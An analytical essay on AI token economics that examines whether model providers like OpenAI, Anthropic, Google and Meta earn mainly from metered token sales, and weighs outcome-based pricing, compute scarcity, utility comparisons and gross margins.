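More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Claude to their own customers (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude tokens through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross reporting), or $80 of revenue (net reporting). Anthropic reports these sales gross, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). Axios warns that OpenAI accounts for some of its cloud sales differently, which makes the two companies' totals hard to compare.

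The accounting hardly changes the metered share, though. If all of Anthropic's cloud sales are metered and make up 40% of its revenue, and the cloud companies keep a fifth of those sales, the metered share for the first nine months of 2026 would be about 77% on a net basis instead of 79%. Even without the cloud sales, it would be about 65%.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each cloud company, how much it pays them, or how many tokens it processes for customers. Strauss and O'Reilly want American regulators to require figures for token volumes and for revenue and cost per token, based on a common definition of a token. They compare this with the rules for oil producers, which must report how much they produce, their average selling price and their cost per barrel.

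If Altman is right that tokens are the product, investors have good reason to ask how many a company sells. But each company defines its own token, and revenue per token would fall whenever customers switched from chatbots to agents, whose tokens are mostly cheap cached input. Token counts would be more useful if companies reported new input, cached input and output separately, as oil producers do with oil and gas.

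### Google and Meta

Google earns money from its Gemini models in at least three ways. Developers and cloud customers pay by the token, individuals and offices pay monthly fees, and advertisers pay to appear in Google Search, where Gemini now writes some of the text. Sacra estimates that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users in August 2026, and notes that Google can also build the model into Chrome, Android and its office software. All of these products use tokens, and Google pays for the chips and electricity, but it doesn't bill most users for the tokens they use.

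Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned nearly three quarters of its 2025 revenue from advertising and about 15% from Google Cloud. Google Cloud also sells storage, office software and ordinary computing, so metered Gemini tokens must have made up well under 15% of the total. Token sales have probably grown since then, but they would have to grow several times over to become Alphabet's main source of revenue, even if advertising revenue stayed flat.

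Google also earns money from Anthropic's tokens. It resells Claude to its cloud customers, owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, for which Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion. Amazon has a similar arrangement, and in one quarter of 2026 it booked more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its advertising business, according to Rijo. Gains on shares and contracts for computing power are not token sales, but both depend on another company selling tokens.

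Meta is even further from Altman's description. Advertising brought in about 98% of its roughly $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Meta uses its models to help choose which posts and ads people see, and for years it let anyone download its Llama language models for free. It released its first paid model in July 2026. Sales of that model would have to reach about $200 billion a year to bring in most of Meta's revenue, which is six times what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

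### SpaceX rents out its computers

SpaceX's AI division develops the Grok models, which it sells through subscriptions and an API. It also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The newsletter Analytics Drift, citing SpaceX's S-1, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month at the full rate, under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Anthropic paid less in May and June 2026, while it was moving onto the machines.

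At the full rate, Anthropic owes SpaceX a flat fee, no matter how many tokens its customers use. The Grok API would have to earn more than $15 billion a year to match that fee. That is unlikely, given that Anthropic, with a much larger business, took nine months to earn $26.3 billion from metered use. However, the fee is less secure than the contracts' end date suggests, because they have a 90-day notice period, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

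Altman told the audience in Washington that a shortage of compute limits how many tokens OpenAI can sell. SpaceX shows that a provider can also rent its machines to a rival during a shortage. This may be more profitable if the rival will pay more than the provider could earn by running its own models on them.

### Models that run on other companies' computers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. These are called open-weight models. Altman said in the same talk that the United States leads in closed models, while China leads in open models and in the cheapest inference for models about two generations behind the best.

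Running a large model costs money even when anyone can download it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, dozens of times the memory of a typical laptop. Hosting companies therefore download the model, run it on their own chips and sell access through an API. Fireworks, an American host, offers Kimi K3 and promises to process requests in the United States and retain none of the customer's data.

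In that case, the customer pays Fireworks, and Moonshot gets a share only if its license or a separate contract provides for one. Moonshot can still sell access to the model, but it has to compete with hosts that didn't pay to train it. Other companies can also build their own products on the model, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did when it built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Altman's description fits the hosts here, which sell tokens from a model they didn't develop, better than it fits the developer.

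Developers can also install a model on a customer's own computers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported in its prospectus that about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from such installations. The customer pays for the system and runs it on its own hardware, so Zhipu bears no cost for each additional token. Such installations are an exception even to the cost reading, which otherwise seems obviously true.

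MiniMax, another Chinese developer that listed in Hong Kong that month, earned about 71% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from apps such as Talkie, where people chat with invented characters, and Hailuo, which generates video. The other 29% came from its API and other services for businesses. Both companies' figures stop before 2026, when coding agents greatly increased the demand for tokens, so API sales may well make up a larger share now.

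### The providers compared

Altman's claim fits Zhipu and OpenAI poorly even if "model provider" means only a company whose product is the model itself. Zhipu mostly sold its model as an installed system, and OpenAI was probably earning less than half of its revenue from metered sales three months after Altman spoke. The narrower definition would exclude the two largest exceptions, Meta's advertising and Google Search, but it would also make the claim nearly circular, because companies that sell the use of a model are the ones most likely to charge by the amount used.

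The table applies the three readings to each company. "Unclear" means that the published figures are too thin or too old to judge.

| Provider | Cost: does it pay to produce the tokens? | Billing: who pays by use? | Revenue: is most of it metered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | API customers, some large companies, buyers of credits | Probably not in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes | API and Enterprise customers | Yes, 79% in January to September 2026 |
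| Google | Yes | API and cloud customers | No |
| Meta | Yes | Unclear for its new paid model | No |
| SpaceX's AI division | Yes for Grok, no for the computers it rents out | API customers | Unlikely while Anthropic pays the full rent |
| Zhipu | Only for models it runs itself | API customers | No in early 2025, unclear since |
| MiniMax | Yes | API customers | No in 2025, unclear since |
| Moonshot | Only for models it runs itself | Its own API customers, while hosts bill theirs | Unclear |

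## Charging by the task or the result instead of the token

In 2026, business customers had the most experience with metered AI, and many were unhappy with it. At the start of June, Altman said that cost, which customers had never brought up before, was "all of a sudden a huge issue". It had become the second most common concern OpenAI heard from them, after wanting simpler AI workflows, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). By the end of October, OpenAI's chair had predicted that businesses would soon stop thinking about tokens, the company was reportedly letting some customers pay based on results, and Altman himself was criticizing token pricing.

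### Budgets that ran out by April

Some companies had spent their whole AI budget for 2026 by the end of March. Altman said this complaint had become a meme, as Morales (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs*, but that doesn't show how many companies had the problem. A company that budgeted $1.2 million for the year and spent it in one quarter would need another $3.6 million to continue at the same pace for the rest of the year.

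Altman said the heaviest user inside OpenAI was getting through about 100 billion tokens a month and, to his embarrassment, someone outside the company used even more. Six years earlier, OpenAI's heaviest user had needed about 100,000. The cost of such use depends largely on how much of it is cached input. At December prices, 100 billion tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $216,000 with the same mix of tokens as the shop's refund agent, or $4 million if they were all output.

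Axios also mentions a finance chief who accidentally ran up a $500 million bill in one month, and Futurism adds that the charges were for using Claude. Neither outlet names the customer, and there is some reason to doubt the figure. Anthropic's metered sales averaged about $2.2 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so this one bill would have made up nearly a quarter of an average month's total.

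Some of the spending bought nothing useful. Companies had begun to rank employees by token use, part of a culture known as "tokenmaxxing". At Amazon, staff ran needless tasks to keep their places on the leaderboard, according to Morales. An employee can double their token count without getting more work done, though a manager who wants people to try AI might reasonably start with that count because it is available immediately and the benefits are not. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, did not yet see a link between token use and useful results.

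Companies then tried to control the spending. Microsoft reportedly cut Claude Code licenses, and Ramp, which makes financial management software, released a tool to track business spending on tokens. OpenAI keeps no leaderboard, and heavy token use counts against employees up for promotion, according to 虎嗅网's *山姆·奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of Altman's October interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Employees who can show that their work is important still get the compute.

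In the same interview, Altman said that a user can tell an agent to do the best it can with $10,000 of compute, and that the agent will stay within that limit. A cap like this limits spending, but the customer may still pay $10,000 for an unfinished job.

### Who pays when a job goes badly

A customer who pays by the token takes the risk that a job will need more tokens than expected or will fail. A fixed price per task moves the token risk to the seller, but the customer still pays for failed attempts. Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only for an agreed result, so the seller bears the cost of failures too.

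| Pricing | If the job takes more tokens | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| By the token | Customer pays more | Customer pays for the attempt |
| By the task | Seller absorbs the cost | Customer pays for the attempt |
| By the result | Seller absorbs the cost | Seller absorbs the cost |

A simpler form of task pricing is to charge for each call to the model. According to 虎嗅网's *白嫖AI的日子，彻底结束了* (2026), a comparison of ways to charge for AI, this is easy to understand but ignores a task's value, so companies use it only for some standardized work. Token pricing follows a task's difficulty more closely, but customers risk a sudden large bill. Outcome-based pricing makes sellers' income less predictable, so only those confident in their product will offer it, according to the article.

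Sellers can be nervous even about charging per call. 吴 (2026), in *AI商业化，还是大厂的一本糊涂账*, describes a company that approached every Chinese AI supplier it could reach in the first half of 2026. It signed a contract with one of them in the morning, and that afternoon the supplier asked to replace payment per call with pure token billing. This is one anecdote about unnamed companies, but the supplier had good reason to worry. In the shop's refund job, the agent's first call had 3,000 tokens of input and its last had 202,000. A seller charging a single price per call would earn the same from both.

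### Agreeing on what counts as a result

Suppose the shop hires a company whose agent answers customers' emails and issues refunds, and pays it $0.99 per resolved email. To calculate the bill, they must first agree on what "resolved" means. Out of 1,000 emails in a month, the agent might reply to 950. Of the people who got a reply, 780 might not write again within three days, and a careful check might show that the agent had solved the problem for 700 of them.

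The shop owes $940.50 if every reply counts, $772.20 if every customer who stays silent for three days counts, and $693 if only solved problems count. Silence is easy to measure, but the agent didn't solve the problem for 80 of the silent customers. Some of them have probably given up and will buy elsewhere next time, and the shop would pay $79.20 for those 80 cases.

The seller's software can record silence automatically, but a person, or perhaps another model, has to judge whether an answer was right. If each check costs a dollar in staff time, checking all 780 silent cases would cost more than the fees. The shop could instead check 100 of them at random and, if 10 turned out to be unsolved, deduct 10% from the bill. With such a small sample, though, the true share of unsolved cases could easily be 5% or 16%.

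The seller earns more for every case it can call solved, and the shop saves money on every case it disputes. Token billing also relies on the seller's count, though an outcome is often easier for the customer to check than a token count. The shop can look up whether a refund went to the right person, but it can't count hidden reasoning tokens.

The buyer and seller must also agree on what happens after a failure. If the agent resolves 700 emails, the shop's staff still have to deal with the other 300. At $5 each, that costs $1,500, more than twice the seller's fees. Waiving a fee also doesn't undo any damage. If the agent sends a $200 refund to the wrong customer, the shop loses $200 and is spared only the 99-cent fee. The seller could agree to cover such losses, but would presumably charge more.

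According to 虎嗅网's comparison, sellers already charge by outcome in customer service and online marketing, where they can measure results. But a measurable result can still be hard to attribute. If an AI agent emails a shop's customers and 100 of them buy something, 60 might have bought it anyway, in which case the agent produced only 40 of the sales. To find that out, the shop would have to leave some customers out of the campaign and compare the two groups. A legal memo or a business strategy is even harder to price this way, because the parties may disagree for years about whether it was any good.

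### What happens to a 99-cent fee when token use doubles

Suppose each attempt to resolve an email uses $0.40 of tokens and succeeds 70% of the time. Each success then requires about $0.57 of tokens ($0.40 divided by 0.7). That leaves the seller about $0.42 from each $0.99 fee to cover its software, staff and profit.

Token use could double while the success rate stays the same, perhaps because a new model reasons for longer. The table shows the effect on 1,000 emails with one attempt at each.

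| | $0.40 of tokens per attempt | $0.80 of tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Total token cost | $400 | $800 |
| Token cost per success | $0.57 | $1.14 |
| Fees for 700 successes | $693 | $693 |
| Seller's result before other costs | $293 surplus | $107 loss |
| Shop's bill if it paid for the tokens instead | $400 | $800 |

At first the shop pays $293 more than the tokens would have cost it, partly as an insurance premium. After the doubling, it pays $107 less than the tokens cost, and the seller loses about 15 cents on every email it resolves. The seller breaks even at about 69 cents of tokens per attempt, so it can absorb a 73% increase. If the token cost per attempt fell to $0.20, the seller would keep the whole $200 saving until the contract came up for renewal or a competitor offered a lower fee.

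A company that makes its own tokens can take this risk more easily than one that buys them. If OpenAI sold the same service and its costs were half its list prices, the doubling would raise its token cost from $200 to $400, and it would still have $293 left. A software company paying list prices would lose money on the same contract.

Outcome-based pricing gives the seller a reason to avoid wasting tokens, since longer reasoning no longer brings in extra money. But it can give the seller a reason to stop too soon. If the doubled token use raised the success rate from 70% to 85%, the seller would spend $400 more on tokens but collect only $148.50 more in fees, so it would prefer to keep the cheaper agent. The shop's staff would have 150 fewer emails to handle, which would save $750, so a shop that paid for its own tokens would spend the extra $400. A seller paid by result would do so only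 if the fee were above about $2.67 per resolved email.

Charging by the result changes the customer's incentives too. A shop that pays nothing for failures has little reason to hold back hopeless cases. A thousand of those would cost the seller $400 and earn it nothing, so the seller would want to limit which emails the agreement covers. A fee per result also does little to prevent needless work. If Amazon's leaderboard had ranked staff by completed tasks, they could have completed more pointless ones.

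### Bret Taylor's twelve-month prediction

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, thinks most businesses will soon leave such calculations to someone else. In an interview with CNBC on 20 July 2026, he said the problems with tokens came from an immature market, and compared them with the early internet, when building a website cost far more than it does now. 许, in *AI将转向“按结果付费”？*, reports that he predicted other companies would take over managing tokens and businesses would pay for outcomes.

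Taylor expected corporate IT departments to become much better at using AI over the following 12 months. They might choose one product for marketing and another for software engineers, so nobody in those departments would need to think about the word "token". Chang (2026), in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*, likewise describes a move toward industry-specific uses and outcome-based pricing within 12 months.

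The introduction to 许's article presents these remarks as a prediction that token billing will end within a year, which goes further than the remarks themselves. A marketing department can stop thinking about tokens while its software supplier still pays for them by the million, just as office workers don't think about the kilowatt-hours their employer pays for.

Taylor's two examples were Ramp's tool for tracking token spending and Harvey, an AI company for lawyers that had begun to manage its clients' token use. Harvey is the better example because its clients don't have to manage tokens themselves. A company that buys a tracking tool is thinking more about tokens, at least for now, even if the tool counts them.

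Taylor also has an interest in the outcome. He co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents to businesses, and he predicted a market in which companies like Sierra turn tokens into finished work and sell that instead. His interest doesn't make him wrong, since he may well have learned from Sierra's customers that they dislike managing tokens. The prediction doesn't threaten OpenAI either, because the companies that take over token management still need a model to run.

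Taylor's doubts about cheap models offer another argument for outcome-based pricing. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the week before the interview, and Taylor said it was still unclear whether the model was really cheaper to use. A business that pays by the token has to work this out itself, but if it pays by the result, that job falls to the seller, who loses money by choosing the wrong model.

On 30 August, The Information reported that OpenAI had in recent months started letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling customer support requests. The article, *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, adds that Salesforce and many other AI providers were beginning to try the same thing. The report about OpenAI rests on a single person with direct knowledge of the matter, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026).

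Customer support is a sensible place to start because a large company gets thousands of similar requests, already knows roughly what its staff cost per request, and can see whether people write back. Other kinds of work will be harder to price this way. The option is also limited to some large customers, and OpenAI was moving toward tokens elsewhere, in its agreements with large companies and in subscribers' allowances. Taylor's 12 months run until July 2027, but as of December 2026 OpenAI's own plans gave little sign that customers would soon forget the word "token".

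### Why customers wanted to keep paying by the token

In an interview that Cheeky Pint published on 29 October 2026, Altman told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that he had come to dislike the token as a unit for billing. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI had planned to quote a total price for each task with its next generation of models instead of charging by the token, but that customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if padding the token count made the work more expensive, because they couldn't see how a total price was calculated.

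This account of the customers' views comes from Altman, who didn't say it was based on a survey. But it goes against his own preference, which makes it easier to believe. It is surprising at first, because customers had told him in June that cost was a huge issue, and a fixed price per task would have protected them from the kind of bill they were complaining about.

The two complaints are compatible, though. A company can want a smaller or more predictable bill without wanting OpenAI to decide what each job is worth. Suppose a shop and a bank each have a job that uses $0.50 of tokens at list prices, and the result is worth $2 to the shop and $50 to the bank. If OpenAI could set a price for each task, it might charge the shop $1.50 and the bank $30. Neither customer could tell how much of the price reflected the work and how much reflected OpenAI's guess about what the customer would pay.

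Customers who pay by the token also keep what they save by using fewer tokens. When the shop cut its model's reasoning, its bill for a reply fell by 74%. At a fixed price per reply, OpenAI would have kept that saving. Big customers had spent much of the year learning to control their token use, so they may have been reluctant to switch to a price that wouldn't fall when they used fewer tokens. These are possible reasons for the objection, and they may have varied by customer.

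It's also unclear what would count as a task for a developer who uses the API. OpenAI receives requests, and 200 of them could be steps in one refund job or questions from 200 customers. OpenAI would have to ask the developer what the job was, or estimate it, and then quote a price before knowing how long the work would take. That is easiest for an agent that OpenAI runs from start to finish, such as Codex, and hardest for software in which the model does only one step.

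Token billing is less transparent than customers might hope. In August, the programmer Armin Ronacher compared tokens to a product with no ingredient list. Buyers, especially those who use resellers, can't easily confirm which version of a model they are getting, or how far the seller has compressed it to make it cheaper to run. 虎嗅网's *你以为买的是DeepSeek Flash，到手可能是1.5 bit 缩水版* (2026) also reports his complaint about caching, whose rules the provider sets. A customer who moves a long job to another model has to pay to process the whole history again.

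If Ronacher is right, customers preferred one opaque price to another. The token price still has some practical advantages. The list price is the same for everyone, the bill shows the number of tokens, and a customer can run the same job on a competitor's model and compare the totals. A negotiated price per task would be harder to compare with other prices.

Research is even less suited to a price per task. According to 虎嗅网's account, Altman said OpenAI had spent about $10 million of compute on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It had spent several hundred million dollars on mathematics altogether. The team didn't know beforehand how many agents to use, how capable to make them, or how long to let them work. Altman expected OpenAI to be able to repeat the proof a year later for a hundredth of the cost. If he was right, a fair price for the proof would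 fall from about $10 million to about $100,000 in a year, and nobody could have quoted the first figure with any confidence before doing the work.

Altman had this kind of use in mind in March when he talked about spending enormous sums on a single problem. A customer could pay for the compute up to an agreed limit, as in his $10,000 example, or offer a prize for the answer and let the seller decide whether to try. The prize would be a form of outcome-based pricing, but few sellers could afford many failed attempts at $10 million each.

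### What outcome pricing changes in Altman's claim

Charging by the result doesn't affect the cost reading of Altman's claim. Somebody still has to produce the tokens in every reply the shop's agent writes, even when the attempt fails. A seller who earns nothing from failures arguably has to watch its token costs more closely than one who passes those costs on to customers.

Outcome-based pricing contradicts the billing reading for every customer who pays this way. The shop's bill depends on how many emails the agent resolved, so two months with the same number of resolved emails cost the same even if the agent used twice as many tokens in one of them. Under the plan Altman described in October, customers of OpenAI's next models would have paid by the task instead of the token, though they would still have paid for failed tasks. Seven months after forecasting that OpenAI's business would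 look like selling tokens, he said that he had tried to stop billing customers by the token and that they wouldn't let him. Their refusal is better evidence for the billing reading than anything he said in March.

Altman also said in March that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", and that part of his remark holds even for the shop. The fee of $0.99 per resolved email is metered, because 1,400 resolved emails cost twice as much as 700, but the meter counts results instead of tokens.

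For the revenue reading, it matters who sells the result. Suppose the shop pays $693 to a software company that buys $400 of tokens from OpenAI. OpenAI has sold tokens, as Altman said it would, and it earns $800 if the agent's token use doubles. The software company sells the result, but it isn't a model provider, so Altman's claim doesn't cover it. Taylor's prediction could come true this way for nearly every business without reducing OpenAI's token sales.

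If OpenAI sells the same service directly, it collects $693 for resolved emails and earns no token revenue from the shop. Doubling the agent's token use then raises OpenAI's costs but not its revenue, whereas on the API it would raise revenue too. The contracts that The Information described appear to work this way, so they are an exception to the revenue reading. But they are an option for some large customers, and would have to become a substantial share of OpenAI's sales to change the overall conclusion.

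## What selling tokens implies for prices, profits and access

Someone has to produce the tokens whether customers pay by the token or by the result, and Altman's main worry in Washington was that there would be too few. According to Rev's transcript, he thought a shortage could force OpenAI to turn customers away, raise the price so far that AI "kind of goes to rich people", or lead society to decide centrally which uses deserved the limited supply. He thinks such central decisions almost always go badly. He said the best answer was "to just flood the market".

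Suppose a provider can serve 100 units of demand a day, and customers want 150 at the current price. If it keeps that price, it turns away 50 units of demand. If it raises the price until customers want only 100, it loses the customers who would pay least. Some of them have no important use for AI, but others have an important use and little money, and the higher price excludes both. A government could try to give important uses priority, by putting hospitals ahead of advertising agencies, for example, but it would have to judge thousands of uses it knows little about. With capacity for 150 units, the provider could serve all 150 at the current price, at least until demand grew again.

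Altman left out a fourth possibility, that the provider itself rations tokens. OpenAI already makes the choice of "this and not that" that he feared society would make. For much of 2026 it limited use through five-hour and weekly caps, and it gives free users tokens that Friar thinks would earn far more on the API.

The compute shortage was real and lasted for months. In June, Axios noted that a lack of compute limits how fast AI companies' revenue can grow. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, still saw the problem at the end of September, when OpenAI was preparing to offer assistants that run all the time. Altman told the Washington audience that large Indian companies wanted to know how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it.

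Altman had an obvious interest in telling an infrastructure conference this, but the argument isn't purely self-serving. Companies can charge more for scarce goods, and a large increase in supply would lower the price of the tokens OpenAI sells.

### A meter for something "too cheap to meter"

In the same talk, Altman said he wanted intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", which he called an old phrase from the energy industry "that didn't quite work". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the phrase famous in 1954 by telling a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity too cheap to meter. Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary nuclear power or fusion. Neither has made electricity that cheap, and American households still pay by the kilowatt-hour. A Gizmodo article described the phrase as a bold choice for Altman,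 since people who live near data centers blame the centers for higher energy costs.

Electricity that was "too cheap to meter" could still have been sold for a flat fee. A nuclear plant uses little fuel for the power it produces, but the plant and the power lines are very expensive to build. If an extra kilowatt-hour had cost almost nothing, households could have paid a fixed charge for the plant and the lines and used as much power as they liked, an arrangement much like a ChatGPT subscription without limits.

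Taken literally, Altman wanted to sell metered intelligence and also to make it too cheap to meter. These goals are easier to reconcile if they apply to different customers. Free ChatGPT users can ask for as many 0.14-cent text answers as they like, so for them tokens are already too cheap to meter. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, who calls GPT-5.6 Luna the closest the industry has come to "intelligence too cheap to meter". But OpenAI still had good reason to meter API customers, because a company that needed 100 million such text answers would have owed $140,000 at Luna's prices at the time.

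Demand may also keep growing faster than prices fall. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar argues that more work becomes worth doing as the cost of intelligence falls. A customer who can now afford an agent may spend more than before, even though each token is cheaper. If Friar is right, many individual questions will become too cheap to meter while businesses' total bills keep growing.

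### What makes electricity and water utilities

A water company usually has no competitor because a second one would have to lay its own pipes under the same streets. Suppose a town has 10,000 households and its pipes cost $10 million a year to maintain and pay off. A single company would need $1,000 a year from each household. If two companies each built a full network and won half the town, they would need $2,000 a year from each household. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly.

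A monopolist could charge far more than $1,000, so governments either own the network or control its prices. In the United States, regulators commonly set a private utility's income like this:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

With $1 billion invested and an allowed return of 9%, the utility can earn $90 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. In exchange, it has to serve anyone in its area who pays the approved rate, and generally has to follow set procedures before disconnecting a customer. Electricity is also a uniform product. In some places households can choose which company sells it to them, but the power arrives over the same wires and runs the same appliances.

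Model providers have no such territory. Woolf points out that programmers can try a different company's model by changing a setting in their coding software. Training does resemble laying pipes, because it costs the same however many people use the model, and rivals that train similar models duplicate much of the expense. So far, several companies have trained them anyway. Their products also differ more than electricity does, since one model can do work that another can't.

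No regulator approves OpenAI's token prices. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at roughly twice the price of GPT-5.4, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*, and three months later it cut the price of a smaller model by 80%. A water company would normally need permission for such changes. OpenAI also has no duty to serve, as a utility does, so it can tell subscribers to wait or announce that a $200 plan will include half as much use.

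Altman borrowed metered billing from the utilities, along with the idea that everyone would need the product. The blog Robo Rhythms quotes a Reddit commenter who thinks the comparison defeats Altman's own case, because electricity companies are heavily regulated and have thin margins. The commenter expects OpenAI to end up the same way. That could happen, but price controls usually exist because customers can't switch suppliers. If AI customers can keep switching, competition might make OpenAI's margins thin even without regulation.

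OpenAI would also lack a regulated utility's main financial protection, which is that it can normally recover an approved investment through its customers' bills. OpenAI has to win customers to pay for its data centers. Gizmodo suspects that the word "utility" hints at government support, and notes that Friar once expected a federal "backstop" for the company's infrastructure and that Altman called the government the "insurer of last resort". Both later retreated from the idea. Gizmodo infers a lot from one word, since Altman didn't ask for a guarantee when he made the comparison. He did say that society should set the rules for AI democratically, but he was talking about how people use it, not its price or who must receive it.

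### Who could be priced out or cut off

Gizmodo wrote that buying intelligence on a meter suggested the "nightmarish image" of someone who can't pay the intelligence bill. People argued about the line again after a clip of it circulated on X in late May. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* reports that critics worried better AI would go to those who could afford it, and that schools, workplaces and governments would come to depend on a handful of companies. Some also objected that the companies had trained their models on the public's writing and art without paying for it, and were now selling the result back.

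Altman had already argued in Washington that the rich get AI first when it is scarce, so the way to protect everyone else is to make it abundant. The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI cut Luna's API price by 80% at the end of July and removed the limit on free text messages in August. It estimates that Luna matches models that were among the best a year earlier, at about 6% of the cost per task. Someone who pays nothing can therefore use something like last year's best AI.

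Last year's best model is good enough for many purposes, but it may not be enough where people compete, because abundant AI can improve everyone's tools without closing the gap between them. If a tenant and a landlord both prepare for a court hearing with AI, but only the landlord can afford an agent that works all night on the best model, the tenant gains no advantage from the fact that both have better tools than people had in 2025.

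A low price doesn't help a person whose account the provider closes, or a school that has built its lessons around a product the provider withdraws. A duty to serve would help, and so would a choice of suppliers. Open-weight models offer some protection, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

### Gross margins and the next model

Whether OpenAI can afford to flood the market depends partly on what a token costs to produce. Benedict Evans's July 2026 essay *Ways to think about token pricing* cites widespread reports that inference has gross margins of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a service, so at 45% a provider spends 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on producing the tokens.

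Even the 55 cents depends on assumptions, because it includes the wear on the provider's servers, or the rent if it doesn't own them, and nobody knows how long the servers will stay useful. Spreading the cost of a $70,000 server over seven years instead of five lowers the annual cost from $14,000 to $10,000, which makes the provider's margin look better for the same server.

The margin leaves out training because the provider pays for it before the first sale, and answering one more question doesn't add to that cost. This makes the margin a reasonable way to judge whether selling another token makes money. It can be a badly misleading guide to whether the company makes money, because a provider that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model, so in practice it has to keep paying to train new ones.

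Suppose a provider has $10 billion of revenue and a 45% gross margin, so its gross profit is $4.5 billion. If the next model costs $6 billion to train, the provider loses $1.5 billion before its other expenses. If revenue triples and the training bill stays the same, it has $7.5 billion left over. If revenue and the training bill both triple, the loss triples too, to $4.5 billion.

Altman is counting on something like the middle case. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* quotes him saying on the Big Technology podcast that inference would become a growing part of OpenAI's computing until it "eventually subsumes the training expense". MBI Deep Dives objects that every other provider has the same plan. Google in particular can afford to keep its inference prices low, which would make it hard for rivals to earn back their training costs.

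Anthropic's stock market filing shows that a provider can at least come close to covering the cost of training, which Evans wrote was far more than the revenue coming in. Yicai's *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 8.4% of revenue, after paying for research and training. But Sacra gives an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of the year.

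Anthropic's gross margin is harder to determine. Before the filing, PitchBook estimated it at about 44% for the second quarter. According to Sacra, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, including what wasn't used to serve customers, took about 48% of revenue that quarter and 58% in the next, mainly because the company had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* takes its much higher figure from the filing. That figure is compatible with Sacra's only if it deducts little more than the cost of serving customers and most of the compute went to training and research. If so, the usual estimates of 40% to 50% were much too low for Anthropic, and its tokens were very profitable before the cost of developing the next model.

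### Evans's case for a commodity

High margins during a shortage are weak evidence of what margins will be when it ends. Evans thinks current conditions make it likely that model providers will sell low-margin infrastructure while other companies make most of the money. Several providers have models of roughly similar ability, built with much the same science and data. He sees no network effect of the kind that made Windows more useful as more people used it. He also notes that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies got back onto the leaderboards within six months, which suggests that a lead is hard to keep.

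His best comparison is with mobile data. Phone companies also sell an odd technical unit that is a poor measure of what the customer gets out of it. Like AI providers, they had a surge in demand that overwhelmed their networks, and they had to buy more equipment. Traffic grew by several orders of magnitude over 20 years. The industry now earns about $1 trillion a year in revenue and spends $200 billion a year on equipment and networks, but its shares have "gone nowhere". The companies that built phones and apps on top of the networks captured the value.

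Evans prefers this to the popular comparison with the fiber-optic cables of the 1990s. Telecom companies laid far more fiber than anyone needed at the time, whereas AI companies can't build data centers fast enough to meet demand. Also, most of the cost of fiber was in digging the trenches, while a provider that wants to sell more tokens eventually has to buy more chips.

Evans thinks something has to change for providers to keep strong control over prices, and he doesn't yet see what it will be. He doesn't claim that the comparison proves anything. Altman had compared OpenAI to both Windows and an electricity utility within six months, and those businesses have opposite economics.

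That seems right about the models themselves, but the comparison with mobile data may be too pessimistic in one respect. A phone network doesn't improve the video it carries, whereas a model does part of the work the customer is paying for, and a better model can do work that a worse one can't do at any price.

### The case for lasting profits

The best evidence against Evans is that customers have kept paying for better models. OpenAI doubled its price with GPT-5.5. In the spring, The Information ran a story headlined *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*. If a lawyer's time costs $500 an hour, spending an extra $5 on tokens to save ten minutes is easily worth it. As long as the best models keep improving, some customers will pay for the newest one, even if last year's is nearly free.

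The number of model providers could also shrink. Evans himself points to chipmaking, where the cost of a leading factory doubled every four years and the number of companies at the frontier fell from dozens to one, TSMC of Taiwan. If training costs rise in the same way, two or three model providers might be left with considerable power over prices. Even TSMC, though, earned $53 billion in its latest year, less than half of what Apple earned.

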